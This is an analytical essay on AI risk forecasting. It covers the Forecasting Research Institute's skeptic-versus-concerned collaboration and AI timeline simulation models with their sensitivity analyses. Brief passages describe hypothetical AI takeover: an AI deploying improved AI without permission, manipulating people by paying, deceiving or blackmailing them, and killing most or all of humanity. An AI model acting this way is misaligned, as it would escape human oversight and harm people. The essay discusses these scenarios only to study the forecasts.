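The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

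Pairs met by video call every two weeks to look for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became hostile. The skeptics also read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays about transformative AI, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

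### How far the estimates moved

| Risk of existential catastrophe | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. But nearly all of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group. It's doubtful that the skeptics moved toward them at all, since the skeptics' median rose while their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic's final figure was higher only because the first one contained a typo. The lowest estimate in the group rose from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold increase that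 makes no practical difference.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, described in the previous section, were reacting to the political response to AI. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose. One had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a less severe AI takeover, and one didn't give a reason. So even the modest convergence in the table is poor evidence that the discussions worked. A control group of equally worried people who only followed the news might have moved just as far.

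Forecasting questions can specify the policy so that news about policy doesn't affect the answers. According to MIT Sloan, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did this with two scenarios, one where governments and organizations carry on as they are and one where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. If the 2023 participants had forecast the risk assuming no new regulation, the three who reacted to policy would have had little reason to change that forecast. The organizers could then have distinguished changes in participants' views about AI from changes in what they expected governments to do.

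The estimates in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* aren't comparable with those in the table because the study counts $100 billion in damage as enough for a catastrophe. For the first scenario, it gives 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030.

### Engagement and understanding

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged enough to understand each other. The organizers had asked participants for three to ten hours a week over eight weeks, and paid for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the maximum paid time, while the median concerned participant spent 31, little more than the 24-hour minimum requested.

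This imbalance matters because the preparation was also one-sided. The skeptics read the concerned group's essays and questioned its experts, but the concerned group had no equivalent program. Many of its members probably knew the usual objections already. The study is still a much better test of whether a thorough introduction to the arguments would make skeptics worry more than of whether a thorough introduction to forecasting would make concerned people worry less.

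At the end, the participants listed the best three arguments on each side. Both groups gave much the same case for low risk:

- Extinction would require many things to go wrong.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- The arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical.
- People can probably control dangerous AI.

They also agreed on most of the case for high risk: that progress is fast, that alignment is a difficult technical problem, that companies have incentives to be careless, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented.

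The lists weren't identical, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that *survival* would require many things to go right. Only one participant seems to have put it that way in the survey, which may explain the omission. The concerned group's version of the skeptics' list had no separate entry for the argument that 2100 is too soon for AI that could cause extinction, although a few members of the concerned group did mention delays in putting AI to use.

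Both are central arguments, as the later results show. It would also have been better if outsiders had judged the summaries without knowing which side wrote them. But after dozens of hours, the two groups could reproduce most of each other's case, so a misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they disagreed by a factor of 167.

Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people thought the other side still misunderstood them or had its facts wrong.

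The choice of participants limits what their failure to agree can show. The skeptics had already given AI extinction a very low probability in a tournament that exposed them to the opposing case, so it isn't surprising that hearing more of it didn't persuade them. People who had never thought about the subject might have reacted differently. The selection also makes the disagreement look much larger than it is among experts and superforecasters in general. In the tournament, the median probabilities of extinction differed by a factor of 8, compared with a factor of 250 for existential catastrophe at the start of the collaboration.

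Open Philanthropy's role is another reason not to treat the concerned group as typical of AI experts. It funded the study, and its staff recommended or approved that group's experts and suggested reading for the skeptics. This probably didn't bias the main result, because a funder that takes AI risk seriously had no obvious reason to want a study in which the arguments it favors persuaded almost nobody.

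### Expectations for 2030

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They certainly did expect different things, as these medians show:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk if yes / if no, concerned | Risk if yes / if no, skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
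| An AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it without asking permission | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Computing power needed for the best performance in a major field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| A solution to alignment that works in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

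The two groups differed most over mandatory testing, which the median member of each considered irrelevant to the risk. They agreed on the chance of a solution to alignment, but learning of one would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry and leave the median skeptic's estimate of the risk unchanged. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution counted, which probably made the skeptics less responsive to it. This disagreement is about how two things are connected rather than how likely either is, the kind that Koçak and colleagues found most often in podcasts.

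We can test the explanation more directly by swapping the groups' forecasts for the METR question about self-replicating AI. The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1%, and the risk at 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. With the concerned group's 25% chance of a yes, the skeptic's overall risk would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.33%. That is three times as high as before, but far below 25%. If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' 1% chance of a yes but kept its own estimates of the risk after a yes or a no, its overall risk would be about 22.8%.

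So even if the two groups agreed completely about what METR will find, they would still disagree widely. The institute is exploring a measure based on this kind of swap, which it calls "counterpart credences".

The study also argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would settle much of it, because they would already disagree less if one did. This doesn't follow, because a large disagreement can last for decades if it depends on one question that nobody can answer yet. Alice and Bob, in the previous section, differed over doom by a factor of 60, but a single question was expected to remove 40% of their disagreement. The study is good evidence against the particular 2030 questions its participants considered, but weaker evidence against 2030 questions in general.

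### Expectations for 2100 and beyond

Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never".

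The skeptics gave several explanations for this long delay. The last few percent of tasks may be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. Physical skills, which an AI would need to gain control of resources, may come much later than cognitive ones. AI might also run out of useful training data. Or people might develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, either because it costs too much or by choice. The median skeptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

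Concerned participants replied that an AI as capable as a human researcher would speed up further AI research, so the last few percent wouldn't take long. They also doubted that it would need robots, because it could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or do much of the work through computer systems.

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI (deliberately, accidentally or through human misuse), the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The last two columns show each group's probability spread evenly over the period.

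| Period | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned, per century | Skeptics, per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 45 points | 10 points |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% | | |

(The skeptics' three periods add up to nearly 40% instead of 30% because separate medians don't have to add up.)

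Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned participants expect almost all of the danger in this century, while the skeptics think it will be slightly greater in the next and continue long afterward.

The thousand-year totals of 40% and 30% are similar, but each covers a long list of disasters, and the two groups were worried about different ones. The concerned group gave a 12% chance to AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. The skeptics gave a 4% chance to human misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being, twice the concerned group's 2%. The totals don't show whether the skeptics expect extinction to come later or expect something milder instead.

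Putting much weight on these totals is also strange, because many participants, especially skeptics, said long-term forecasting is very unreliable. Most of the evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from geopolitical questions with deadlines of two years or less.

Another source of disagreement was whether a very destructive AI would kill everyone. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%. If we assume that an existential catastrophe would have to include such an event, the initial medians imply a 78% chance that the event would lead to existential catastrophe for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics. By the same logarithmic accounting as before, this difference explains about 37% of the gap between the groups. The rest comes from disagreement about whether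 AI would kill that many people at all.

Blake, the skeptic in the METR example, compared humans to cockroaches. People kill the ones in their homes, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. Riley, a concerned participant, thought that a system willing to kill 60% of humanity would have no particular reason to spare the rest. It might want the energy and materials the survivors use, want to stop them from resisting, or kill them as a side effect of huge construction projects.

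Riley's argument is stronger if the AI is already so powerful that survivors can't stop it, while Blake's is stronger if finding them would take a lot of effort. Their dispute therefore depends partly on the disagreement about capabilities. Both arguments also assume that the AI has some reason to harm people. Skeptics generally accepted that dangerous goals were possible, but saw no good reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones. Concerned participants thought that humans would be an obstacle to almost any ambitious goal an AI might have.

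Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence should make them more or less worried. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The concerned group was also split, with five becoming more worried and six less. The two groups' estimates of how likely such growth is didn't overlap, ranging from 15% to 75% in the concerned group and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics. Most economic arguments about AI concern this probability, but settling it wouldn't help much if people couldn't agree on what explosive growth would mean for the risk.

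### Worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues' remaining hypothesis is that the groups disagree about more than AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The skeptics started from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many other large animals died out after humans arrived on their continents, and considered it an extraordinary claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

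Teshi, a concerned participant, connected this to how each group calculated. Skeptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, which gives a low risk. Concerned participants tended to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive, which gives a high risk. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute. A participant could do both calculations to check for missing routes and badly estimated steps. If the risk of extinction and the chance of survival don't add up to 100%, at least one of the calculations is wrong.

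The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter under the institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if they reason the same way about other subjects. If they reason this way only about AI, it may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break from the past needs a theory to explain why, while someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past as evidence.

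The first commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even if it's understandable that people make them. They thought that if such an argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The commenter also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

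The failure to persuade the skeptics is a good reason for people in the concerned group to be less confident, but it is weakened by the fact that the eleven skeptics were chosen partly for their low estimates. Failing to persuade eleven randomly chosen superforecasters would be much stronger evidence against an argument. The tournament's larger sample of 80 superforecasters is better evidence, although critics doubt that those forecasters had heard the best arguments.

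In the tournament, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, which is some evidence of a general difference between the two groups. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a general tendency to expect disasters can't explain all of it.

The evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than for the others. It comes mainly from the organizers' interpretation of comments and calls, and the hypothesis is partly a way to explain whatever disagreement the others did not. The institute noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and wondered whether personality plays a part. A proper test would be to give both groups questions on other subjects, including some where precedent and theory suggest different answers, and check whether they split in the same way.

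### Later exchanges and a larger panel

Persuading people is difficult in other fields too, so the AI results don't show that adversarial collaboration is ineffective. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when each side's theory held and when it failed. The scholars had the advantage of being able to run new studies together, while the AI participants in 2023 had only each other's arguments and the news. The evidence the AI participants agreed to look for won't be complete until 2030.

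People have tried to use parts of the method in public debates. In Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Kokotajlo and Ball debated whether the government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market. They then made the best case for each other's views, attacked their own arguments, and looked for new solutions. This format is probably more useful to an audience than an ordinary debate, but without estimates from before and after, it's hard to know whether either man changed his mind or which assumption their disagreement depends on.

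The institute now surveys a much broader panel, LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI is defined here as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that agreement comes before 2100, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Accepting both the 80% and the 2050 date therefore implies only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

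Superforecasters expect AGI only three years sooner than experts do, but the two groups may still disagree about risk. In 2023, the skeptics and concerned participants also gave almost the same chance of very capable AI by 2100, yet their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

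## Simulation models and their sensitivity to assumptions

The LEAP panelists named a date for AGI directly, while a simulation calculates one from parameters that an analyst enters. These include how quickly AI systems are improving and how good they would have to be to do a programmer's job. Anyone who rejects the date can change the parameter they disagree with and see how far the date moves. The models below estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will improve afterward, but not the chance of a catastrophe.

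### From a doubling time to a date

METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals, so the simplest forecast extends the trend to a target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Suppose that the current horizon is 16 hours, and that AI could take over programming once its horizon reaches either a month of work (167 hours) or a year of work (2,000 hours). The first target is 3.4 doublings away and the second is 7.0. (The figures are invented.)

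| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 167 hours | 14 months | 24 months | 10 months |
| 2,000 hours | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months |

The slower doubling time adds 10 months if the target is a month of work and 21 months if it is a year. So two people who disagree only about the doubling time will be further apart on the date if their target is a year of work than if it is a month.

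The doubling time probably won't stay constant over several years, though. Companies may be unable to keep increasing their computing power at today's rate, which would slow progress. AI systems that help with AI research would speed progress up. Doublings might also get easier as horizons lengthen, if the skills needed for a one-year project are mostly the same as those needed for a two-year project. Larger simulations are designed to include all of these effects.

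### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. That December, the group published a new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power grows tenfold and software becomes five times as efficient, effective compute grows 50-fold.

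Users set the current time horizon, its doubling time, how much easier or harder successive doublings get, and the horizon at which AI could do all of a project's coding. They also set how much AI already speeds up programmers, how fast the project's computing power and staff will grow, and how quickly AI improves at research. Only some of the default values come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

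The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute this requires, then simulates how soon the project reaches that amount. As AI does more of the coding, researchers can set up experiments faster, which speeds up AI progress.

In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researcher in *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes human researchers unnecessary.

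The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. Some simulations get through this stage in months. In others, progress stalls until the project has more computing power.

Much depends on a ratio called *b*. Suppose that AI makes software research a certain number of times faster, and that this number keeps doubling. Then *b* is the time that one doubling takes divided by the time that the previous one took, if research taste is the only thing improving. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months:

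| *b* | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 4.2 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.2 months | 45 months | 13 years |

With *b* at 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process, and the model includes one.

The value of *b* depends on how fast AI improves at research and how fast new ideas become harder to find. In the AI 2027 model, the formula was *b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1), where *r* is above 1 if AI's improvement is the faster of the two. That model used 2.77 and 1.56 for *r* at different points, which makes *b* 0.64 and 0.78. The new model's median case is equivalent to an *r* of about 0.79, so *b* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

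The uncertainty is large, however. *b* is below 1 in 38% of the new model's simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Superintelligence would also arrive sooner than *b* alone implies, because the project keeps acquiring computing power and automated coding still helps a little.

### One model, two forecasters

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on AI 2027, use the same equations with different parameter values. Each then adjusts the result for things the model leaves out.

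In December 2025, Lifland's values gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, moving its date for a somewhat more capable coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. But he adjusted toward faster progress after the automated coder, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model doesn't let AI speed up the design and production of chips.

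Kokotajlo kept the model's median, late 2029, but widened the distribution on both sides. He put 9% on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% on there being no AGI even in 2050. His reasons for an earlier date were a strong intuition that automated coding was less than five years away and some private information. But he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and thought a later date was more cautious.

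The two men's parameter values put their medians only about a year apart, but these adjustments widened the gap to about two and a half years. Most of their disagreement is therefore over how far to trust the model, which a comparison of their settings on the model's website would not show.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). (Lifland's starting point is mid-2032 in the December post.) METR had revised its measurements, and new systems had kept up the faster trend that began in 2024. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed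 him so much.

The simple formula shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. If the current 80% horizon is one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, his old values give 69 months. The new doubling time alone would shorten this by 19 months, the new target alone by 9, and both together by 25. The full model moved by only about 18 months, partly because its later doublings are faster, which leaves less time to cut.

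Lifland and Kokotajlo had both complained that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute it requires. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

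time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which would put the automated coder in spring 2028. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and employees in an Anthropic survey reported an average of 4. These starting values would give 44 and 13 months, respectively. Uplift is still a better basis for the forecast than the time horizon, because researchers can measure today's uplift with better experiments, whereas no experiment today can establish which horizon an automated coder will need.

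All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods differ only in how they set the requirement for an automated coder, and they share assumptions about computing power, staff and the effects of automation. The same people also chose the values for each method. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own uplift values.

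Before the August update, some of the forecasters predicted when milestones would actually occur, including any delay from government intervention, while others assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Since the update, all their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects regulation to slow AI could therefore accept every parameter in the model and still expect a later date.

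### Models with a different structure

Tom Davidson's takeoff model predates METR's trend and instead sets the required level of AI capability by estimating the computing power needed to train AGI, using the human brain as a guide. His median estimate was about 10^36 calculations with 2022 algorithms. The model divides AI research into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. The time between automating 20% and 100% of the tasks depends partly on how much extra effective compute the last ones require.

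The *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website draws parameter values from Davidson's own distributions. The median date for AGI is 2043, with a 10% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 20% chance that it comes after 2070. In the median simulation, it takes 2.9 years to go from automating 20% of the economy to automating all of it. The AI Futures Project says that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model to reflect this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

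GATE, a model by the research organization Epoch AI, uses the same approach to training requirements. It also simulates the wider economy, so the growth that AI causes can feed back into AI progress. With its median parameters, it gives AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Model has no such feedback loop, and Lifland adjusts for faster progress after the automated coder partly to make up for this.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, went in the opposite direction and removed as much as he could. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while the one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. Its two equations show how a simulation of this kind works:

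growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of them doubles the number of people on each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labor and extra computing power help, respectively, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

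The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into f, the share of tasks that are automated. E is the effective compute needed to automate half of them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 toward 1. The simulation starts with today's values, calculates how much S grows over a short period, updates f, and uses the new f to calculate the next period's growth. It repeats these steps until f passes 99%, and the date when that happens is the result.

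The parameter v, which Kwa calls the automation velocity, has a very large effect. He assumes 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. To get from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold at the low end and about 240 million-fold at the high end. By his assumptions, it is currently growing about 13-fold a year (2.6-fold from computing power and 5-fold from software). If that rate stayed constant, this growth would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end.

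Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, close to the AI Futures Model's dates, even though he left out time horizons, research taste and the possibility of complete automation. He concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The comparison is encouraging but not very precise, because automating 99% of AI research is a different milestone from automating all coding, and Kwa changed several assumptions at once. Most of his changes delay the date and one brings it forward, so some of the agreement may come from differences that cancel out.

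The structure matters more for what happens after AI takes over research. Davidson and Houlden modeled that period separately in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and estimated a roughly 60% chance that software progress would accelerate after an initial jump, even with no additional computing power for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves fast enough to produce acceleration without help from coding or computing power in only 38% of simulations. The two conditions aren't identical, but part of the gap between the two figures comes from what each team measured. Davidson and Houlden mostly used trends in how much computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance, while the AI Futures Project used estimates of how quickly AI's research judgment improves.

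### Three kinds of sensitivity analysis

A *one-at-a-time* analysis changes a single parameter, holds the others at their usual values, and records how far the result moves. Testing a low and a high value for each of 33 parameters takes only 67 runs, including one with every parameter at its usual value. But the findings can depend heavily on the usual values the analyst chooses.

A parameter that the AI Futures Project calls the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, or *d*, illustrates the problem. It is the difficulty of each doubling of the time horizon compared with the one before. If *d* is 1, every doubling is equally hard. If it is 0.9, each one is 10% easier. When the first doubling takes *t* months, and ignoring other influences on the pace of progress, *n* doublings take

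*t* × (1 − *d*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

In the earlier example, the horizon is 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months. Lowering *d* from 1 to 0.9 shortens the wait from 13.5 months to 12 if the target is a month of work, and from 41 months to 26 if the target is ten years of work. An analyst who used the one-month target would conclude that *d* hardly matters, while one who used the ten-year target would rank it among the most important parameters.

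A *variance-based* analysis, often called Sobol analysis after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, varies all the parameters together. It uses Monte Carlo simulation to find out how much of the spread in the results each parameter explains. For a parameter X and a result Y, the main measure is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y|X] is the average result when X is known, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An S of 40% means that learning the true value of X would, on average, remove 40% of the variance in Y. This is the same idea as VOI, with variance in place of the log score.

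Suppose that each of the four waiting times in the first table (14, 24, 28 and 49 months) is equally likely. Their variance is 165. If we learned the doubling time, our average estimate would become either 20.7 or 36.2 months, and the variance of those two averages is 60. The doubling time therefore explains 37% of the total variance. By the same method, the target explains 59%. The remaining 4% is an *interaction*, the part that depends on the combination of values. So although the doubling time has twice as much effect with the longer target as with the shorter one, an analyst who ignored the interaction would still describe this example well.

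Sobol analysis needs many more runs, often tens of thousands for a large model. Its ranking of parameters depends on the analyst's uncertainty as much as on the model, because the analyst chooses the input distributions. A parameter with a fixed value explains none of the variance, however badly chosen that value is. An analyst who is certain that the target is a month of work would therefore find that the doubling time explains all of the variance.

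*Structural* sensitivity analysis means changing the model's equations. An analyst can switch off one mechanism, replace one curve with another, or compare models from different teams. The possible structures don't form a range that a computer can sample, as parameter values do, so someone has to think of each alternative.

### Which inputs matter most

The AI Futures Project has done a basic sensitivity analysis, and the main sliders on its website control the model's five most influential parameters. METR reports that changing one parameter, *d*, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa objects to the model depending so much on *d* because he thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate *d* precisely.

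In December 2025, Kokotajlo made every doubling of the time horizon equally hard and kept his other values. His forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, the forecast moved back to 2030. He wasn't sure the rest of his values would still make sense, because someone who expects steady doublings probably also has a different idea of what a long time horizon means. Changing one parameter at a time can easily produce combinations of beliefs that nobody holds.

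Kwa tested his model by fixing one parameter at a time and drawing the others at random. Slow automation (a high 1/v) and rapidly diminishing returns to software research (a high β) delayed the date most. The median was still 2034 with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, and it reached 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6. The relative importance of human labor and computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model.

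Kwa believes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Many people who expect a later date do so because they think progress will stall, and testing v or β in a model that assumes continued progress can't show how likely that is.

### From January 2027 to December 2031

The AI Futures Project provided the largest structural test so far when it replaced its own model. Both versions can predict the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A superhuman coder would be as productive as a project with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With Lifland's median parameter values, the older AI 2027 model predicted January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031.

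| Change | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| New parameter values | About 1 year |
| Less benefit from AI research automation before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | About 1 year |

The two years in the second row have several causes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The new one allows for improvements becoming harder to find. The old model also assumed that AI would give researchers a large boost well before it could replace programmers. About half of that boost came from a programming error, and the rest from an optimistic choice of curve.

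The AI Futures Project says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. Consistent with this, new parameter values account for only a fifth of the delay, and just over half of that (0.6 years) comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected.

The new model estimates a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the date by which the old model gave it a 50% chance. Running the old model more times would not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same equations. A distribution from a single model covers uncertainty about its parameters but not about its equations, so it understates the true uncertainty, in this case by years.

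The five-year difference also depends on which version of the old model we use. If all doublings of the time horizon are equally hard, the old model gives September 2028 instead of January 2027, and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal brought some of these problems to light in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The post examined the code behind the scenario and argued that its structure had very little support.

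The criticism focused mainly on the time horizon curve. In nearly half of the simulations, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

The starting point matters little in that model. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder there is a horizon of ten years, which the curve reaches in about 37 months from the model's initial 15 minutes. Starting from 15 *nanoseconds*, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, takes about 45 months, or eight months longer. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change would add more than 13 years.

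The 10% was also a guess, but the original model kept it fixed in every such simulation. A Sobol analysis would therefore have given it an importance of zero, although titotal found it to be one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues defended the shape of the curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Because they measure a task's length by how long it takes people, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential trend would never reach. They also argue that very long projects mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so AI should progress more suddenly on them than on short tasks that each need different knowledge.

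A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon would also be finite, if hard to measure. This is partly a dispute about definitions. The commenter is right if the horizon measures a task's difficulty, because some tasks will always be too hard. But if it measures performance compared with people, an infinite horizon only means that AI is reliable enough on everything people can do. This second definition implies that the trend must speed up at some point, but not that the speedup has begun or that it is 10% per doubling.

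The reply to the nanosecond example is better. The group thinks the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a system with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. If we extend the curve backward from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in this way, the first doubling takes 16 years and an infinite horizon is 163 years away. So the starting horizon does matter if the modeler changes the doubling time along with it. The date still depends mainly on the current doubling time and the 10%, and there was almost no data to support the 10%.

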